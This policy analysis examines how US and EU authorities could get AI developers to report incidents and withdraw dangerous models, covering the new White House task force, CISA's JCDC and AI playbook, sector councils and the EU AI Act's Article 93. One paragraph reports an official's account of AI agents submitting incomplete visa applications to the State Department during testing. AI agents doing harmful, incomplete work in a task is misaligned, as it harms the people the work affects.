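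The task force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the task force's work includes examining how companies already report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better using its existing powers. Accounts differ on when the 120 days began. Counting from the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline at 12 February. Either way, the recommendations are due within two weeks of the last date in the accord's timetable.

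At the meeting where it adopted the charter, the task force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The study will cover three areas, of which "model control and accountability" is the most likely to include withdrawal. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan, who cites a Bloomberg report based on a White House account.

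The task force's leaders were blunter with the companies, warning that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". As reported, the warning sets no deadline for notification, so a developer can't know when one becomes late. California's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents is clearer. "Inadequate corrective action" is even vaguer, since it could cover a company that refuses to restrict a dangerous model or one that patches it badly.

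Michael is responsible for building the reporting system. Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. Including jailbreaks makes the system more useful in an emergency, because a jailbreak can become known before anyone has used it to cause harm. But people find jailbreaks all the time, and most give an attacker little of value. If companies had to report every one, officials would struggle to pick out the few that mattered, so Michael will need to set a threshold. The scoring method Anthropic proposed in June would be one starting point.

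It isn't yet clear whether reporting will be compulsory. On 17 October Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He gave the example of an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. This was a request for corrective action, but it concerned agents under test, and Clayton did not mention withdrawing anything.

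Kupor has gone a little further on verification. In a 12 October interview, summarised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said that developers must notify the government when problems arise and that officials would not simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance and enforce it. This would close the accord's largest gap, since findings would no longer have to stay with the board. His remark in the same interview that there is "no magical kill switch" was about slowing AI development across rival countries, so it is weak evidence of his view on withdrawing a single model.

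With the system under Michael, a warning that might justify a shutdown would go first to an official from the department that most wants AI models to stay available. He is also an awkward recipient for Anthropic's warnings, because his department designated the company a security risk in March. On the other hand, his department can handle classified evidence and would need to know quickly about a fault in a model that its own personnel use.

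The Justice Department has also created a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose members include the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the department's National Security Division. A departmental memorandum of 13 October, which became public on 5 November, makes it the department's "principal point of contact" with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review (2026). That role links two parts of the government, so a developer with an urgent jailbreak would have little reason to call the task force. The task force matters to developers because it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, and Trump's June order told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

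A company that reports an incident quickly might therefore be giving evidence to prosecutors. Its lawyers will want to review the report first, which will delay it, and the companies with the most serious incidents have the most to fear. The Justice Department could reduce this problem in its planned guidance on judging companies' compliance measures, for example by counting prompt notification in a company's favour.

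### Who could ask for a withdrawal

Even a good reporting system would shorten only the notification time. Suppose a developer tells Michael's office that a deployed model has a serious jailbreak, and that it wants to keep the model online during the two days it will spend on a patch. Michael could ask the developer to withdraw the model at once, but no commitment obliges it to agree or even to reply by a set time. If the developer refused, Michael would have to find another agency with the legal power to act, as a government tester would. The task force's leaders include no one from the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic.

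One argument for leaving the commitments as they are is that Clayton wants a candid exchange between companies and the government that doesn't hold up development, and developers would probably be less candid if they expected every report to lead to a shutdown. This argues against automatic withdrawal but, as with the testing agreements, doesn't rule out a deadline for replying. The task force could also have developers state in each report who in the company can switch the model off that night and how to reach them.

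## The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a precedent

Since 2021, the US government has had a reporting channel like the one Michael is building, but for cyberattacks. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a voluntary partnership in which CISA and private companies exchange warnings about attacks and software flaws and plan how to respond. Some of the companies that might receive a withdrawal request, such as Microsoft and Google, have belonged to it from the start. In January 2025, CISA published guidance on using it for AI.

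### Members and channels

CISA launched the JCDC in August 2021, after Congress called for a joint planning office in that year's defence act. The first partners included cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), telephone companies such as AT&T and Verizon, and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These companies often see an attack before the government does, because it crosses their networks or hits their customers. The FBI and the NSA also take part and can add what they know about the attackers.

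A member gives CISA technical details, such as the internet addresses an attacker is using or a sample of malicious code. In return, the member gets warnings based on other members' reports, contact with government analysts and a say in joint plans. Most daily work happens by email and in shared chat channels. Between emergencies, CISA and the members write plans for particular problems. In 2023, for example, they published a plan for the remote-access software that IT contractors use to manage small businesses' computers, because an attacker who takes over one contractor can reach all of its clients.

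Membership commits a company to very little. It can keep quiet about an incident or ignore CISA's advice.

### The Log4j response

JCDC's first big test came within months, from a flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software that records what a program is doing and is built into thousands of other products. The flaw was easy to exploit and could give an attacker broad control of a computer. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found it in November 2021 and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. Someone else made the flaw public before Apache had released a fix, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security had created to study major cyber incidents.

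| Date | Days since first report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | 0 | Alibaba's engineer reports the flaw to Apache |
| 9 December | 15 | The engineer warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat |
| 11 December | 17 | CISA announces a JCDC leadership group to coordinate the response |
| 17 December | 23 | CISA orders federal civilian agencies to fix or disconnect affected systems |
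| 22 December | 28 | CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies in four allied countries publish joint advice |

Security Management's *The Long Tail of Log4j* describes the engineer's second email. Within two days of that email, CISA had organised its partners. The joint advice took eleven more days, but CISA issued its own guidance in the meantime. CISA's order of 17 December applied only to government agencies, because CISA had no comparable power over companies.

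The board praised the cooperation and CISA's "innovative response actions", but responders had trouble finding authoritative information on what to do. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and attackers had generally used it less than many experts predicted. These findings are weak evidence that the response worked, because many organisations did not record attacks and reporting was largely voluntary. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, told CBS News that the lack of a federal reporting requirement might have limited what the board could learn.

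Log4j resembles a model with published weights more than a hosted one. Nobody had a list of who was using it, so defenders first had to search their own systems, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. JCDC's method of sharing advice widely and letting each recipient act on it might therefore be most useful for downloadable models.

The board also looked into press reports that China had punished Alibaba for telling Apache about the flaw. It could not confirm them, but it worried that China's mandatory disclosure law might give the government access to flaws before they were fixed and might deter researchers from reporting them to developers. A compulsory system for reporting jailbreaks would raise a similar concern, because the agency receiving the reports would collect working attacks.

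### The AI playbook

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) adapts this method to AI. It is a guide for companies that build, sell or use AI systems, and about 150 specialists contributed to it, partly through two tabletop exercises.

Its core is a checklist for reporting an incident or a vulnerability. The reporter describes what happened, how someone first noticed it and how certain the information is. The checklist also asks for the model's name and version, the outside systems it could reach, the estimated number of people affected and any fix already in place. For an attack that works through a prompt, CISA wants both the prompt and the response that shows it succeeded. A completed checklist would give a developer most of the evidence it needs to judge a withdrawal request. Partners can email the checklist or use an encrypted web form, and CISA welcomes incomplete reports.

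The sender uses a colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely the information may be shared. Red limits it to the people who receive it, amber to their organisations and, in some cases, their clients, and green to the wider security community. Clear information may go to anyone. A company reporting a jailbreak that still works would probably choose red, and could issue a clear version after fixing the flaw. The code itself has no legal force, so the markings depend on trust.

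CISA then combines the report with others, checks and analyses it, removes identifying details and adds context. Depending on what it finds, it can warn victims, share ways to detect the attack, publish advice or work with partners against the attacker's infrastructure. This list is not exhaustive, but it does not include asking a developer to restrict a model. Rollback appears only in the checklist, as an example of a remedy a company might report having used.

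A longer edition of the playbook includes a case study on PyTorch, a widely used free software library for building AI models. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software, giving it the same name as a component of PyTorch's test version. For about five days, people who installed the test version on Linux in the usual way got this package, which copied files and login keys from their machines. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the component and told users to uninstall the malicious package. JCDC is best suited to this kind of incident because anyone who learns the package's name can check for it, although the maintainers could not remove it from other people's computers.

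The playbook has two limits that matter more than anything in its checklist. All action under it is voluntary, and it is not intended to cover "AI safety topics", which CISA defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. CISA tells companies to handle those risks promptly through their own procedures. A company could use the playbook if a criminal used a hidden instruction to make its AI assistant leak customer records, but not if its chatbot started giving workable advice on making a pathogen, which is a much stronger reason to withdraw a model. An opinion piece in CyberScoop counted the checklist among the playbook's most notable elements but argued that later editions needed additions.

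### Legal protection for sharing

Companies share more readily when their lawyers are confident that a report won't be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides much of that confidence. It lets companies give the government "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose, even where other laws would forbid it. A company that follows the Act's rules keeps its legal privilege and its rights in proprietary information, and the public cannot obtain the report through a freedom of information request. Regulators may not use it in enforcement. If the company sends the information through the Homeland Security system that the Act requires, it is also protected from liability.

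The Act gives prosecutors more freedom to use shared information than it gives regulators. The government can use that information to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, so the Act would only partly reassure a developer worried about the Justice Department's new task force.

Information about an AI incident qualifies only if it meets the Act's definitions. An indicator can describe a way of defeating a security control, which the Act defines as a protection for information systems and the data on them. A prompt that makes an AI assistant hand over private files probably fits. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent probably does not, because the safeguard it defeats protects people rather than systems or data. Developers may therefore have less legal protection for reporting the most dangerous jailbreaks than for reporting others.

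The Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again in early 2026. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he insists on adding a provision about speech.

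The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations urged Congress in November to keep that clause, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began moving a spending package that might include the defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text, so it is unclear whether the extension will survive.

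Companies could still contact CISA after a lapse, but more of them would want a lawyer to read the message first, which could easily take longer than the technical work. Industry groups also warned in July that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, which relies on the Act's protections.

### Assessments and staffing

Independent reviewers have examined CISA's automated sharing system more closely than JCDC. The Act requires this system, which passes indicators between computers without an analyst reading each one. In 2024 an inspector general criticised CISA's threat sharing, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that a federal agency, which the inspector general did not name, had raised concerns about the programme. A year later DHS OIG, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, recommended only that CISA decide whether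 to keep the automated system after September 2025. These criticisms concern a neighbouring programme, but they suggest that legal protection and a working connection don't by themselves make organisations share.

The evidence on JCDC itself is thinner and less independent. The companies that CISA quoted when it launched the playbook were all enthusiastic, as expected in a press release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported on AI and cybersecurity. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that experts GAO consulted want a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act. House Democrats have called on GAO to examine how cuts at CISA have affected CISA's work.

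CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025, about a third of its workforce. Virtually all its senior officials had left by mid-2025, according to an internal memo described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. JCDC probably suffers more from such departures than a regulator would, because it depends on members knowing and trusting particular analysts. The published figures don't show how many staff JCDC itself has lost.

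The administration now wants to restore some of CISA's staff. In November 2026 the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected to hire over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. New employees need security clearances, and about 250 recruits were waiting for theirs in September. But the administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate about 867 positions, more than the hiring drive would add. The proposed cuts include work on stakeholder engagement, which covers relations with companies and other outside partners. At his confirmation hearing, the nominee to lead CISA, Michael LoSapio, declined to say whether he would ask for more money, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

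### What carries over to AI models

The practical parts of JCDC would transfer easily. Developers and officials could use the same kind of shared channels, markings and checklist for a dangerous model as for a software flaw. The checklist would need one more line for the time it would take to switch the model off. CISA would also have to drop the exclusion of risks to life, or another agency would have to run a parallel channel for them.

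There is already a risk of too many reporting channels. If a developer's model finds a flaw, the developer could reasonably report it to JCDC, Gold Eagle or Michael's office. From early 2027, many companies will probably also have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, according to The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). None of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders are from CISA, so the agency with the most experience of such reports may have little influence on the new system.

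JCDC has no means of getting a reluctant company to act. It shares information and advice, and its members decide what to do with them. This works reasonably well for software flaws, because an organisation that installs a fix protects itself, though many still delayed fixing Log4j, partly because the upgrade could disrupt their operations. But a developer that withdraws a model mostly protects other people, and a single refusal would leave all of them exposed.

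Giving JCDC the power to order models withdrawn would also discourage the information sharing it depends on. Companies share partly because regulators may not use their reports in enforcement. If a developer reported a jailbreak under the 2015 Act and the Commerce Department then ordered the model offline because of that report, the developer could argue that the government had broken the law. The department might have to get the same evidence from another source, such as CAISI's own tests, which could take days. Congress could write an exception for emergencies, but companies would then have a reason to withhold the most important reports.

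## Sector councils and the proposal to make frontier AI a critical infrastructure sector

JCDC's members are mostly technology and security companies that see attacks early. The US government has an older and larger system for industries whose failure would endanger the country, such as electricity, water and banking. Officials know which executives to call in these industries and write plans with them before an emergency. Frontier developers have no council of their own in this system, but an August 2026 proposal would give them one.

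### Sectors, councils and sharing centres

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government divides this infrastructure into sixteen sectors and gives each a lead agency, formally called a Sector Risk Management Agency. For example, the Department of Energy leads the energy sector, and CISA leads eight sectors, including information technology and communications.

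Each sector has a coordinating council of infrastructure owners, operators and trade associations. The sector's lead agency and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) jointly chair a matching council of federal, state and local agencies, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), an industry body that collects warnings about attacks from its members and passes them on. A hospital's security team might hear from its ISAC every day, whereas a coordinating council deals with plans and priorities.

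Designating an industry as critical infrastructure has limited legal effect. It determines which agency is responsible for the industry and makes companies eligible for federal help, which is often free. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, this help includes security software, threat intelligence and support during an incident. Designation does not give the lead agency the power to order a company to stop operating, which has to come from another statute. The electricity industry is an example of a council and a statute working together.

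### The electricity council in a winter storm

Electricity is part of the energy sector but has its own council, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. Its members are chief executives of power companies and leaders of trade associations. Their government counterparts include senior officials from the White House, cabinet agencies, federal law enforcement and national security organisations, according to the council's brochure (2017). The council has a crisis playbook for executives and officials, which it has tested in exercises.

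In January 2026 forecasters expected a severe storm, Fern, across much of the country. On Thursday 22 January the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, wrote to the companies that run regional power grids. He asked them to stay in contact and be ready to use backup generators at data centres and other large sites, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026). The council held its first call on Friday morning, when chief executives from every part of the industry spoke with senior officials from the Department of Energy, DHS, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the National Energy Dominance Council. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned power companies, said the purpose was to keep communication open in case affected companies had needs they could not meet themselves.

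Forecasters saw the storm coming, so the people who might need to make decisions had already spoken before it hit on Saturday, and nobody had to spend time notifying them. By Wednesday evening power companies had reconnected about 685,000 customers, according to the Edison Electric Institute (2026), but that figure doesn't show how much the calls helped. When a tester finds a jailbreak, there is no day's warning, and a council would have to assemble the same people within an hour or two.

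Wright made the binding decisions, not the council. On Saturday he used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to authorise the Texas grid operator to deploy the backup generators. That weekend he also issued an order letting PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid operator, run certain power plants regardless of limits in environmental permits or state law, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Amid Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

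PJM had applied for its order, as the American Public Power Association (2026) noted. A company may want an emergency order as legal cover for something it would like to do anyway. An AI developer that had guaranteed its customers a minimum uptime might want one if its engineers already thought a model should go offline, because the order might protect it from claims for breach of contract. A council call would be a convenient place to ask for one.

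The comparison is limited because both orders were meant to keep electricity flowing. Power companies and the government wanted the same result, and the argument was about which rules to set aside. In a withdrawal request, the government asks a company to stop providing its service, and the council's record offers little evidence of how executives would respond.

### The end of protected meetings

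The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public, balance their membership and keep public records. In March 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a legal framework that exempted the sector councils from the Act. DHS (2006) justified the exemption by citing advice that disclosing discussions of infrastructure weaknesses would tell the country's enemies how to attack a particular system most effectively. Members of the public could still request records under the Freedom of Information Act, although many participants believed they could not.

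DHS renewed the framework in September 2024, but Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, ended it in March 2025. The sixteen councils could no longer give officials joint advice in private without breaking the rules on advisory committees, according to *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by a former CISA employee. Many infrastructure companies also lost access to threat intelligence and support they had come to rely on.

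The electricity council held its storm calls during this gap, so emergency calls can apparently go ahead without the framework. This is probably because telling officials which lines are down isn't group advice. Planning was more vulnerable to the loss because it requires companies to admit weaknesses in front of competitors and regulators and then make joint recommendations. A standing arrangement for withdrawing AI models would need both emergency calls and this kind of planning.

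On 1 July 2026, DHS announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Like its predecessor, it is exempt from the advisory committee law. CISA must post an agenda for each meeting but keeps the meetings closed, according to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*. The framework runs for two years, and the Homeland Security Secretary can extend it.

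ANCHOR-CI differs from CIPAC mainly in who may join and who decides. As well as sector councils, CISA can now set up councils for particular regions, for industries that don't fit into a sector, and for threats that affect several sectors at once. The former CISA employee suggests AI threats as a subject for one of these cross-sector councils. CISA also approves every council, its leaders and its members, whereas industry used to organise the sector councils largely by itself. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, who now runs a non-profit that promotes cooperation between sectors, warns that requiring CISA's approval could slow decisions and make discussion less candid. She also notes that the founding notice omits most of the old charter's detailed rules on membership, ethics and records.

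Industry also objects to the legal risk. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, CIPAC protected participants from liability, so executives could discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble, and the new framework lacks this protection. The protection may have been weaker than executives believed, because the Homeland Security Act provision behind both frameworks concerns advisory committee rules, not lawsuits. But lawyers who believe it is gone will still advise their clients to say less. In November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

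### The AI information-sharing centre

The Trump administration proposed an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. DHS was to set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director so that critical infrastructure sectors could share information on threats to AI security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and told reporters he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced the center's opening since.

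Some of the delay may reflect doubt about whether the centre is necessary. Soon after the plan came out, IT-ISAC, the ISAC for technology companies, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use the existing centres. IT-ISAC is one of those centres and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its point is reasonable. A bank that learns of an attack through an AI system already reports it to the financial sector's centre, and would have to decide whether to report it to the new centre too.

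Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, has since taken over part of the job. It checks reports of flaws that AI models have found and removes duplicates, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Participation is voluntary. When the White House announced the group in July, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said its members included developers of open-source models, The Straits Times reported in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Their membership is useful because nobody can recall a downloaded model, and warning the hospitals and utilities that attackers might target is one of the few remaining measures. But Gold Eagle deals with flaws in other companies' software, while an AI ISAC could also warn operators that a model they use is faulty or about to go offline.

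### The case for designating AI

The most detailed proposal is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov. It recommends that the President designate AI as a separate critical infrastructure sector in a national security memorandum. The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres built for AI, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA would be the best lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and handles problems that affect more than one of them.

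Kelly and Maksimov apply a four-part test that CISA proposed in 2021. The industry must form a coherent sector, its disruption must be debilitating, its risks must be poorly managed under existing rules, and coordination must bring a real benefit. They argue that AI passes because banks, power companies and the military increasingly depend on it, and because a few developers build the models that everyone else uses. One compromised model could therefore cause failures in several industries at once.

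The memorandum would bring AI into the government's national risk plan, published every two years, and have intelligence agencies assess threats to the industry and share what they can. The government would also identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. The clearest new duty for developers would be to follow CISA's coming 72-hour reporting rule. The rule would cover the theft of a model's weights but, like the 2015 Act's protections, probably not a jailbreak that endangers people rather than computers. Kelly and Maksimov separately ask Congress to have CISA develop enforceable security standards. Neither part of the proposal would let the government order a model offline.

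Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers invest too little in responding to failures because each pays the full cost while the benefits spread across society. He proposes standing venues for coordination, partly modelled on critical infrastructure. Hersman (2026) argues instead for an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. The Australian charity Good Ancestors has proposed extending the SOCI Act, Australia's critical infrastructure law, to AI infrastructure.

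### The objections

Two other industries have been proposed as sectors and rejected. In 2023, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank, recommended designating space systems, and CISA had suggested considering both space and the bioeconomy. President Biden added neither when he renewed the sector system in April 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough.

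Kelly and Maksimov reply that no existing authority covers AI as a whole and that AI has unusual weaknesses, such as attackers corrupting the data a model learns from. This answers the objection to designating the bioeconomy better than the objection to designating space. Their main evidence for designating AI is that it has become part of almost every industry, and officials gave that same reason for not designating space.

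A new AI sector would overlap with existing ones, because frontier models reach customers through cloud services and communications networks that already belong to other sectors. Under the proposal, infrastructure built specifically for AI would move into the new sector, so Microsoft, for example, might have one data centre there and another in an existing sector. The overlap would do less harm if CISA led the new sector, since it already leads the IT and communications sectors. But Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expects a turf war over the choice of lead agency, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken a larger part in AI policy. He said that everyone in government has to agree on the lead agency, which makes documents that name one hard to finish.

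An easier option is to make frontier AI a subsector of IT. The electricity industry doesn't have a sector of its own, but its chief executives can still join calls with the government through its council. CISA's director can also add individual companies to existing councils under ANCHOR-CI, or create a council for AI, without waiting for the President. Either action by the director would provide the closed meetings and the contacts, but not the incident reporting or the place in the national risk plan.

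Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the government eventually to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. But he cautioned that the sixteen existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function, so designation alone guarantees little. Electricity is probably one of the better sectors, and a new AI council might resemble one of the weaker ones.

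Large companies could also dominate a council. Only a few firms build frontier models, so they would be the main source of advice on the standards they would have to meet. The former CISA employee writes that the old sector councils could be stagnant and that newcomers faced barriers. CISA's new control over membership reduces this risk, but a director could use it to remove a company in dispute with the administration. Anthropic would have reason to worry about that, because the Defense Department designated it a security risk in March.

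The companies that depend on AI seem to prefer looser cooperation. In May, trade associations from energy, finance, healthcare and other industries asked the administration to work with AI developers and infrastructure operators on voluntary practices (Salivio, 2026, *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination*). Infrastructure companies have also expanded their own Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which had nearly 50 members in six sectors by the autumn. In November, chief executives from six more sectors joined, and the alliance published guidance on preparing for AI-driven attacks (Business News This Week, *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*).

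The larger difficulty for a withdrawal request is that a lead agency's job is to keep its industry running. Kelly and Maksimov are mainly concerned with attackers who might steal, corrupt or disable AI systems, but in the emergencies that call for withdrawal, the model itself may be the danger. An agency that has spent years protecting AI services from interruption could be reluctant to ask for an interruption.

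If the lead agency had mapped which hospitals, banks and utilities relied on a model, officials would know what an interruption would disrupt. They could then ask for a narrower restriction, or warn those customers to switch to a fallback before the developer cut access. The sector councils could pass on that warning if someone had decided beforehand who would call them.

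## Legal powers already in force

Coordinating councils and reporting channels can't make a developer switch off a model, so officials need a statute if the developer refuses. Most AI laws now in force only require developers to report incidents. A duty to withdraw a model requires the developer to end access when officials tell it to, or face a penalty.

The European Union's AI Act appears to be the only law that explicitly gives officials this second power over general-purpose models. China can order companies to suspend generative AI services, and Italy once used data protection law to similar effect. US officials have to adapt laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, as they did with export controls in June 2026.

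### The European power to request a withdrawal

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on safety state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed these duties would fall on about 5 to 15 companies.

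*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can first demand documents and information under Article 91, and must set a deadline for the answer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

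The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the weights, the source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators are testing. These powers are broader than those any published testing agreement gives UK AISI.

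Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a developer comply with its general duties under the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

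The Commission can ask for a mitigation, such as a new safeguard, only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal, the more severe measure, doesn't mention an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore ask a company to take a model offline based on a jailbreak that UK AISI had sent it that morning, but would have to test the model itself before asking for a patch. A court would probably still expect good evidence before accepting that a withdrawal was necessary.

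Rollback is not on the list by name. It could count as a mitigation, which would require an evaluation, or as a restriction, which would not. For finished AI products, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as taking back or disabling what customers already have. It has no separate definitions for models, so an official who wanted to cut off existing users would be wise to ask for both withdrawal and recall.

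A request under Article 93 has legal force because the Commission can fine a company for ignoring it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The article sets the same maximum for all four types of offence, although Christoph gives a lower one for refusing information or access. The Commission may be unable to charge a company for each day that a model stays online, because the article mentions periodic payments when explaining how to calculate the amount but authorises only fines.

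The Commission's power covers only the EU market. A developer could comply by blocking European customers while still serving everyone else. An attacker in Europe could then try to reach the model through a server in another country. The developer would also need to identify the European customers of every app built on its model.

### How long a European request would take

The AI Act sets no overall timetable, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose the Commission gives a developer two weeks to answer an information request, then takes a week to consult the Board and demand access, and the evaluators need three weeks. The developer then normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides on a measure, under a rule the Act borrows from EU product safety law. On this timeline, the Commission would request the measure about eight weeks after its first letter.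 Only the ten days come from the law, and I think the other figures are optimistic.

If the developer refused, the next step would be a fine, which takes longer. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the model could stay online throughout. Christoph takes the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others soon after that law took effect, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case.

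The Commission can act faster in an emergency. The information request and the structured dialogue are optional, and the Commission can postpone the developer's hearing if the matter is too urgent to wait. Under the implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. Interim measures require an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the developer must appear, on first examination, to have broken the Act.

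The Commission's power to order interim measures for general-purpose AI models has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't cover a model that is dangerous even though its developer has followed every rule, for example because someone has found a new kind of jailbreak. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93 of the AI Act. Second, the Act doesn't mention interim measures for these models. The Commission created them in a regulation based on its power to set procedures for evaluations and fines, so a developer could argue in court that the legislators never gave it the power to order them. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem because it provides for interim measures itself.

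A case from April 2024 suggests how quickly European officials can act when they choose to. The Commission threatened to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded users for watching videos, and gave the company two days to respond. TikTok suspended the scheme on the second day. The scheme was new and ran in only two EU countries, so TikTok lost little by suspending it.

The Italian case is closer to a model withdrawal. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data because it doubted that the company had a legal basis to do so. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. Data protection authorities across the EU still have this power, but they can use it only when the complaint concerns personal data, so it would be of little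 use against a model that helps people write attack code.

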